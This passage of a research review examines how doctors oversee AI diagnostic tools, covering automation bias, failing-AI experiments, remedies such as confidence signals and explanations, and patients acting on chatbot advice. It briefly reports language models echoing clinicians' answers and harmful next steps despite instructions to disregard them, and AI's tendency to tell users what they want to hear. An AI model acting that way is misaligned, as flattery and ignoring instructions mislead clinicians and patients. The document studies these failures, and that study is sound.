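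To separate the two readings, researchers could give several groups of doctors the same flawed text but tell one group that ChatGPT wrote it, another that a senior colleague did, and a third that it came from a medical website. If all the groups make errors equally often, Zwaan and colleagues are right, but if doctors make more errors when they believe a machine wrote the text, automation bias is causing some of the errors. Recording what each doctor looks up would also help, because a doctor with automation bias should search less. The trial would have to be large, because the difference between groups would probably be smaller than 14 points, and detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many doctors.

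The trial should also include a group with no advice. Both groups in the Qazi trial had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any help from correct advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 111 medical students, included a group without AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. This suggests that most of the gap is harm from wrong advice, at least among beginners. Experienced doctors may benefit more from correct advice or be better at resisting wrong advice.

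This dispute matters more to hospitals than to patients, because the remedy depends on the cause of the error. Warning doctors about machines could help if they trust machines too much. If they instead believe any fluent text that looks medically sound, the hospital needs to give them an independent way to check the facts.

### An AI that gets worse

An AI tool may work well for months and then fail, for example because of a software fault or a change in the patients it serves. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people listening to heart sounds would notice such a failure. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who still practice under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

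Each participant heard 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, each with an AI recommendation, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations by hand so that one was wrong in the first block of ten recordings, four in the second, five in the third and all ten in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

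| Block of ten recordings | AI's accuracy | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1 |
| Second | 60% | 4 |
| Third | 50% | 5 |
| Fourth | 0% | 10 |

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants were right only when they rejected its answer. The 58% is therefore also a detection rate, the highest of the four, but it overstates how well they recognized errors, because classifying the heart sounds at random would have given 50%.

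In the first block, participants made the opposite error and rejected correct recommendations. The AI was right in nine cases out of ten, so participants would have scored 90% by always agreeing with it. They scored 81%, so their oversight failed the demanding test even though the AI was working well. They must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the one wrong recommendation.

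Afterwards only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Participants could have noticed it from how often they disagreed with the AI. If a listener were right 80% of the time on her own (an invented figure) and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would disagree with it on two or three of the ten recordings in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. That many disagreements would be easy to notice, but many participants seem to have taken them as a sign that they were wrong themselves. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their trust in the AI fell significantly only in the last block, and then only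 from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to reject more of the wrong advice. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, but in the last block the group that saw the AI first did better, at 65% compared with 52%.

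The result is too weak to show that forcing does harm. The paper reports a significant difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks (p = 0.037). But a simple comparison of the last block alone, with 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, gives a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 7, which could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that writing down an answer did not protect people from abandoning it.

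Unaided accuracy in the group that answered first stayed steady across all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation. From the second block on, participants' final answers were better than the AI's but worse than unaided answers, so the check failed even the lenient test. Participants had often heard the murmur correctly and then changed their answers because of the AI.

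It is uncertain how far these results apply in a clinic. A real tool is very unlikely to decline from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, and a subtler fault might be harder to notice. Besides listening to the sound, doctors in a clinic can take the pulse, ask about breathlessness or order an ultrasound scan. Experience made no difference to the results, which makes the large share of students less of a concern, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out a difference.

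### Learning from what happens to patients

Schlicker's participants could check the AI only against what they heard themselves. In ordinary practice, doctors also eventually learn whether their patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would use such outcomes to correct an AI that was wrong from the start.

Two online experiments had 105 and 118 participants, who described themselves as practicing doctors. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease, one after another. A label, supposedly from an AI, marked 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the participant rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

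In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. They also rated it as more effective in the "highly sensitive" group, at 69.5 against 51. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

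Their own choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. The average physician would have seen roughly these results (calculated from the treatment and recovery rates):

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Untreated | Recovered without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |

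More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, as one would expect from the label, but only because more of them got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

Sixty patients may be too few for that. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the difference between their recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 points. A physician who relied only on the recoveries could not have ruled out that the drug worked 20 points better in the first group, which is about what the participants believed. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label could be sensible deference, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug. Some patients also went without a useful treatment because of the label, though this is easier to see from outside the experiment.

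Physicians' errors were harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover without the drug.

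The wording of the question may explain some of this. Ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so perhaps many physicians reported that figure without subtracting the percentage who recovered untreated. This would be a general mistake about evidence, unrelated to the AI. It does not explain why ratings differed by about 20 points between two groups of patients who had recovered equally often.

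These results also bear on the reply by Zwaan and colleagues. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had run the same task with ordinary internet users, without attributing the labels to an AI, and those participants made the same mistakes. The two studies differ in both the participants and whether the labels were attributed to an AI, so they can't replace a proper comparison, but they fit the view that a wrong classification misleads people whoever supplies it. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the system as reliable or felt positive about AI did not follow the labels detectably more closely than the rest.

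### Doctors who hold on to their own answers

In the web experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists mostly relied on the AI too little. They knew that it was 80% accurate. Their own first ratings of the skin images were right 63% of the time under the paper's strict scoring, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. But they barely changed their ratings, and their accuracy rose by one percentage point. They reached 65% with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have scored 79%.

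The dermatologists caught 44% of the AI's errors, but they also ended with an incorrect rating in 30% of the cases where its advice was correct (calculated from the paper's counts). At those rates, their oversight would improve on the AI alone only if the AI were wrong in more than about 40% of cases, and this AI was wrong in 21%. The doctors did slightly better with the AI than without it, so the pair still passes the lenient test. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, but those with over five years in the field improved about as much as their juniors.

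The paper also reports that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, which would mean they could tell the two apart to some extent. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It appears when reliance is measured by the weight of advice, but it reverses when reliance is measured by complete changes of mind. The dermatologists gave up a right answer 14% of the time after wrong advice, and a wrong answer only 10% of the time after correct advice.

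The scoring can produce such a contradiction because a rating counted as "malignant" only above 60. A doctor who wrongly rates a melanoma at 30 and then sees the AI's correct rating of 80 has to move up 31 points before her answer counts as right. Another doctor who correctly rates it at 65 and then sees an incorrect 20 has to move down only 5 points before his answer counts as wrong. This experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that doctors can distinguish good advice from bad.

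Dermatologists do not represent all doctors, and clinicians change their diagnoses far more often on other tasks. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed photographs of ears before and after seeing an AI's reading. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its diagnosis in 79% of those cases. Accepting it was usually wise, since after seeing the AI's reading the clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

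When these clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases. The professors rejected it most often, in about a third of disagreements, but even they were right in only 11 of those 26 rejections. In 33 of the 46 lost diagnoses, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer and the clinician changed it anyway, so deference doesn't explain most of these losses either.

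Together, the ear and skin experiments show that the same habit can be good or bad depending on the tool. Clinicians who accept four out of five recommendations do well with an accurate AI but would have done terribly with Schlicker's failing one. Ideally, clinicians would adjust how much they rely on a tool as its accuracy changes, which Schlicker's participants did too slowly.

In some tasks, it is hard to say what counts as an error. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation in which doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI's suggested doses. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. But their prescriptions before seeing the AI's suggestions varied widely, even though they all had the same information about the patient. Answers about a heart sound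 can be marked against a reference diagnosis, but when good doctors disagree about a dose, researchers can test only whether people stop clearly unsafe recommendations. The detection rate therefore leaves out recommendations that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

### What the wider research measures

These experiments are a small part of a large field, and their results are rather discouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey of what researchers have studied), screened 17,463 records published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found 140 empirical studies of people working with AI in health care. Most reported benefits, particularly in diagnosis from images and test results, where the research is concentrated. Fewer studies dealt with screening and triage, treatment decisions or administrative work.

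Most studies can report benefits even though doctors miss many AI errors. If an AI is right much more often than the doctor, using it can improve her results even when she misses most of its mistakes, as happened with the pharmacist in the invented example. Vinas and colleagues add that favorable results usually come from studies of AIs with low error rates. Such studies are a fair guide to whether an accurate tool helps on average, but they provide little evidence of what a doctor would do when the tool fails.

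The review also found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task. Far fewer looked at effects on patients or the health service, which task performance may not predict. A doctor may correct a diagnosis on a screen without changing the patient's treatment, and a missed error may do no harm because a nurse or the patient notices it later. Papers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. This is a serious gap in the case for human oversight, since safety is the main reason for having it.

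### Planted errors, short tasks and older models

Because the researchers controlled which advice was wrong, they can say with some confidence that the wrong advice caused the wrong answers. This is the main strength of planting errors, and observing doctors at work cannot fully replace it. The detection rates generalize less well to other settings.

The AIs in these experiments were wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. The AI's error rate was 21% in the experiment with dermatologists and 22% in the one where physicians edited drafts. It was 50% in Schlicker's experiment as a whole and for the doctors given flawed advice in the Qazi trial. If people grow less watchful as errors become rarer, clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in these experiments. But researchers choose errors that are plausible and clinically important, and some of a real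 tool's mistakes will be easier to spot.

The absence of a patient could also affect the results in either direction. A doctor may read less carefully because nobody will come to harm, or more carefully because she knows she is being studied. She also loses her best means of checking the advice. The father's own doctor could open his record or telephone him if she doubted a reply about his tablet, but a participant with a recording or a vignette has to judge the reply largely by what it says. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how doctors respond to wrong advice when they have little else to go on than of how often that advice would harm patients.

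Short experiments also cannot show effects that take months to develop. The doctors in the Qazi trial had 75 minutes, and Schlicker's participants heard 40 recordings. Over a year, a doctor might learn that a certain tool always gets kidney doses wrong and look out for it, or she might stop reading its drafts after the first few hundred good ones.

GPT-4o supplied the text in two of the experiments, and newer models make different mistakes. The difference affects the error rate more than the detection rate, because planted errors test the reader's vigilance, whichever model wrote the surrounding text. The model hardly mattered in two other experiments, since Schlicker and colleagues edited the recommendations by hand and Vinas and colleagues invented the labels. But if the errors that remain in better models are subtle, doctors may catch even fewer of them. Results with newer models are beginning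 to appear. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-5.1 to test a remedy.

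## Experiments on making clinicians' checks work better

A hospital could get its doctors to catch more of an AI tool's errors by making them suspicious of it, but they would then also reject more correct advice. A useful remedy has to help them tell wrong advice from right, so a fair test counts the correct advice they reject and the time they spend checking, along with the errors they catch.

Few remedies have been tested this way. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that the publications it covered mostly recommended remedies without evaluating how well they work. Individual experiments have evaluated remedies, though several measured only overall accuracy.

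### Confidence signals

A signal that marks doubtful AI recommendations could help doctors who can't check every one thoroughly. In their second trial, Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal on 72 doctors trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

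The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues whenever they opened one. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the case at hand, with a traffic light beside it. The registry entry by Qazi and colleagues sets out how the signal works:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
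2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% (an invented figure) and the three ratings were 90%, 80% and 70%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red. A green light requires complete confidence from all three models.

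Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap between flawed and error-free advice in the first Qazi trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors.

This figure doesn't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on right advice. If it is an average over all six cases, doctors may have gained about 15 points on the three flawed cases and nothing on the others. Or they may have gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the others because they had become too suspicious. In a hospital whose AI is wrong 2% of the time, the first pattern would help slightly, but the second would do more harm than good.

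I expect the signal itself to work less well outside the trial, because other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones.

GPT-5.1 also helped rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. A gap in its training data that causes a mistake may also lead it to rate that mistake highly, and the other two models may share the gap. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that doctors heed a good signal than that a hospital can produce one.

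The trial also tested both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. Colours may suit doctors better than percentages, since the 12 clinicians interviewed for *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) disliked probabilistic language. A light is quick to read, but a red one helps only if the doctor then has time to look into the case.

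### Who answers first

Cognitive forcing is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first.

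A randomized trial found no advantage in letting the clinician go first, despite the good case for it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Of these doctors, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote down their answers with the help of ordinary references, then pasted them into the system along with the case. The system could also compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticize each one.

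The AI-first group scored 85% overall and the clinician-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of 10 points, but not one of 3. Both orders helped, since the clinician-first group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answers. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

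These results don't show which order protects better against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who followed it more closely would usually score higher. Schlicker's experiment did include a failing AI, and answering first gave no protection there either.

One reason may be that doctors readily abandon what they have written. In the clinician-first group, 14 doctors never asked the AI a follow-up question, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading its output. Across that group's 146 cases, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were a single point on a four-point scale.

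The clinician-first group also spent longer on each case, 688 seconds compared with 631 for the AI-first group, though the difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the gap became statistically significant and grew to 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 cases.

A less obvious drawback was that the doctor's answer influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did, even though the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, and a doctor who sees her own mistake in the AI's list may become more certain that it is right.

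*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer models. It ran 61 cases 20 times each through GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and measured, among other things, how often a model repeated a harmful next step from the clinician's input. As a simple precaution, the software could store the doctor's answer and show the model only the case.

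### Explanations and citations

An explanation should let a doctor check the AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Image explanations, an early hope for doing this, typically highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 clinicians in *JAMA*. As Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarize it, systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from wrong advice.

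Such explanations add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. A highlighted patch shows which part of the scan the AI's prediction was based on, but the doctor still has to judge whether that patch is a tumour.

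Image explanations seem quick to use. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating fetal age from scans took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them. Times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance, but there could also be a small real delay.

LLMs can generate written explanations for their advice, which give a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. A control group worked without AI, and the other three groups received GPT-4's advice in different formats.

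| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the AI's own diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 points higher than those given the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But the step-by-step advice was also right in one more case out of 20, which would raise the score of a radiologist who always followed it by 5 points. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give every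 group the same diagnoses and vary only the text around them.

The explanations were also longer than the plain answers, at about 189 words compared with 63, so doctors may not read them in full. When Rahdari's interviewees chatted freely with an LLM, they tended to scan its answer for one confirming detail and move on. They engaged more critically when the interface laid out the AI's reasoning visually.

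Citations let doctors check an AI system's answer more directly, by comparing it with its source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer itself, and then gave a final answer.

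Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they dealt with disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought a source backed the AI:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

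Physicians were much more likely to accept good advice when it came with a source that appeared to support it, but such a source also made them much more likely to give up a correct answer. If the father in the earlier example takes ibuprofen, a chatbot might tell him it is safe with his new tablet and cite a page about paracetamol. Because the page is real and about painkillers, a hurried reader could easily think it supports the claim.

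Looking for support is still a sensible habit. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the rest. But because most answers had apparent support, these figures imply that a doctor who accepted every such answer would accept 11 of the AI's 24 wrong ones.

The physicians' final answers were correct in only 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, a detection rate of 34%. Their final answers were also wrong in about 10% of the decisions where the AI was right (both percentages are calculated from the paper's counts). Overall, the physicians working with the AI scored lower than the 87.5% the AI would have scored alone, so they passed the lenient test but not the demanding one.

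All the physicians saw citations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without any. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomly assign which sources would seem supportive. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have read the source more generously, in which case her doubt caused both the rating and the change of mind. The numbers in the second row are small, but the gap between 35% and 92% is unlikely to be due to chance.

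### Warnings about error

Warnings are very easy to display, and Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Lay participants played clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours of cell was more common. An AI that made systematic errors helped them with the first 60 pictures, and they then classified 25 more on their own.

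In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but the students who read the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes after it was removed. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over.

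The third experiment added a group that worked without AI throughout. Participants who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning prevented only some of the extra errors that using the AI caused.

Doctors might respond differently. The task was also easy enough for people to do well alone, so it is a poor test of the main drawback of warnings, which is that people may reject advice they need. A general warning doesn't indicate which recommendations to doubt. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer AI recommendations after reading about the AI's performance, whether the text gave an error rate or an accuracy rate.

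Suppose a warning leads the overseer from the earlier arithmetic to catch 60% of errors instead of 50%, but also to wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs instead of 3%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the errors left after her review, including wrong rejections, fall from 124 to 120 per 1,000 outputs, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, they rise from 77 to 85. A warning is therefore more likely to help when the AI is less accurate.

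### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide AI advice that is likely to be wrong, so that clinicians can't defer to it. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a second model hides the first model's predictions that it rates as poor. Clinicians see the remaining predictions and decide the other cases without AI advice.

The paper tested this rule in a simulation. Hiding poor predictions improved joint performance when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing all predictions worked better when the AI was more accurate. The results were largely the same under different assumptions about how readily clinicians accept advice.

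Even doubtful advice can be better than the doctor's own judgment. In an earlier example, an AI marked 100 of its outputs as uncertain, and 15 of them were wrong. A doctor who accepted all 100 would be right 85 times. If the software hid those outputs, a doctor who is right in 90% of these cases on her own would do better, but one who is right in 80% would do worse. Her accuracy has to be measured on these cases, because cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her.

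Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that also presents selective withholding as a way to reduce automation bias. But a simulation can't show how real doctors would react. They might assume that any advice they still see has passed a test and check it less carefully. They would also have to work through the cases where advice is withheld without help, which would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

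### Planted test errors

A hospital could mix known errors into the outputs its doctors review, count how many they catch and tell them afterwards what they missed. This would measure the detection rate directly, which is rarely possible with ordinary records. It would also make errors more common, which might help if reviewers miss them partly because they are rare. Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 outputs from an AI with a 2% error rate would roughly double the number of errors.

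The two Qazi trials come closest to this, but they used planted errors to study doctors in a single session, and neither tested whether practice with such errors makes doctors better overseers. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice before a tool is introduced, soon afterwards and whenever the workflow changes. They say their proposed safeguards still need testing.

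A hospital would need a fair number of planted errors to estimate a doctor's detection rate. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way, but reviewing that many planted errors takes time away from real patients. The hospital would also have to count how many correct outputs she rejects, since a doctor who expects planted errors may start to see errors that aren't there.

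Planted errors must never reach a patient. When a doctor approves the AI's output before it is used, the software can remove each planted error as soon as she decides. If she reviews the output only after it is used, a planted wrong dose would already have taken effect, so the hospital could run such tests only on invented patients.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
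|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals | Probably reduce it | Unclear | Moderate: one randomized trial with 72 doctors and planted errors |
| Clinician answers first | Unclear; less deference in one account, no protection from a failing AI | May increase it when the AI is accurate | Weak: small experiments with conflicting results |
| Image explanations | No significant reduction | Little or no effect | Fairly strong: a randomized study of 457 clinicians, with a smaller one pointing the same way |
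| Step-by-step LLM explanations | Unclear | Probably reduce it | Moderate for accuracy, weak for reliance: the explained advice was also more accurate |
| Citations | May increase it when a source seems to support a wrong answer | May reduce it when a source supports a right answer | Weak to moderate: 46 physicians, no group without citations |
| Warnings about error | Reduce it somewhat | May increase it | Weak for clinicians: three experiments with lay participants |
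| Withholding doubtful advice | Reduces it by removing the advice | Deprives clinicians of useful advice when the AI is better than they are | Weak: mainly simulation |
| Planted test errors | Unknown | Unknown; could increase it | Very weak: the Qazi trials used them for measurement, not training |

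## How patients and older adults respond to AI advice and to a professional's check

When a patient uses a chatbot at home, the patient is often the only person who can catch a wrong answer. How much a professional's check would help depends on how often patients act on wrong advice without one, and on whether they become less careful when told that a professional is checking. Researchers have partly answered the first question but have barely studied the second, especially in older people.

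### Whether older people rely on AI too much

Older adults generally trust AI less than younger adults do. In spring 2026, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, mostly through Instagram. The 880 who had used AI for a health matter rated their trust in it from 1 to 5:

| Age | People who had used AI for health | Average trust |
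|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 138 | 4.09 |
| 25–34 | 267 | 4.21 |
| 35–44 | 221 | 2.91 |
| 45–54 | 128 | 2.52 |
| 55–64 | 93 | 2.17 |
| 65 and over | 33 | 1.76 |

The last row covers only 33 people, an unusual group that makes up 69% of the 48 respondents aged 65 or over. By contrast, *Older Adults’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey of 1,008 American adults by MIT's AgeLab, only 28.3% of those aged 60 or over had used AI-enabled technology at all. Even so, the American survey's results were similar. About 36% of its older respondents considered AI a valid source of advice, and 35% did not trust it at all to give good advice.

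An experiment that measured behavior also found that older participants relied less on AI. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, had 216 people in the UK judge whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won their matches. When a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, they saw the AI's answer and could switch to it. Participants switched 45% of the time, and the probability of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. Over 40 years that would be about 14 points, but the average participant was 34, so the estimate is a poor guide to how 80-year-olds behave.

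Lower reliance is not always better. The AI was right in 62% of the disagreements, so a participant who always refused its advice would have done worse than one who always took it. The age estimate combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so the older participants may have avoided some of the AI's errors, missed some of its good advice, or both.

Older adults can have low trust in AI on average even if those who use it rely on it too much. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 older adults use health chatbots and act on 60% of the wrong answers they get, while 600 of 1,000 younger adults use them and act on 40% (all invented figures). If every user gets one wrong answer, 120 older people and 240 younger people act on it. The older group suffers less harm in total, although each older user is at greater risk than a younger one.

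That can't be the whole explanation, because the 33 older Poles were users and still reported very little trust. People also act on advice they distrust. Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan (2026), in *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging*, reviewed 59 studies of older adults and found that distrust often led to "selective reliance" instead of refusal. One participant used a password manager but kept a back-up in case it made an error. The father with the new tablet could take a similar sensible precaution by ringing his pharmacist, but someone who doubts a chatbot and has nobody to ring may follow its advice anyway.

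In the Polish survey, 43% of those who had used AI for health had made a health-related change because of it without first consulting a doctor. Most changes involved diet, supplements or over-the-counter medicines, but 56 people had stopped taking a medicine. Among people with the same level of trust in AI, Wójcik and colleagues found no association between age and making such changes. However, people with more trust made more changes, and older respondents had much less trust, so they may well have acted on AI less often overall.

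Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, suggest why digitally experienced older adults may be at particular risk. People who are good with devices consult AI more often and so see more wrong advice, but their skill with devices does not teach them to judge a medical answer. In the paper's statistical model, how much AI consultations improved health decisions depended on whether people were aware of AI's limits and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The argument is plausible, and it implies that training older people to use chatbots without training them to doubt the answers could increase overreliance.

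Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show whether distrust keeps older people away from AI or whether disappointing answers made them distrustful. They also cannot show whether 30-year-olds who trust AI today will grow warier with age. Most importantly, the surveys did not record which AI answers were wrong, so nobody can use them to count cases of overreliance.

### What people do with a chatbot and no overseer

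*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use AI on their own. Each of 1,298 UK adults received one or two of ten medical cases. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions, so participants' answers could be checked.

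Three groups consulted an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which did not use chatbots, chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

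Much of the models' knowledge never came up in conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out necessary facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

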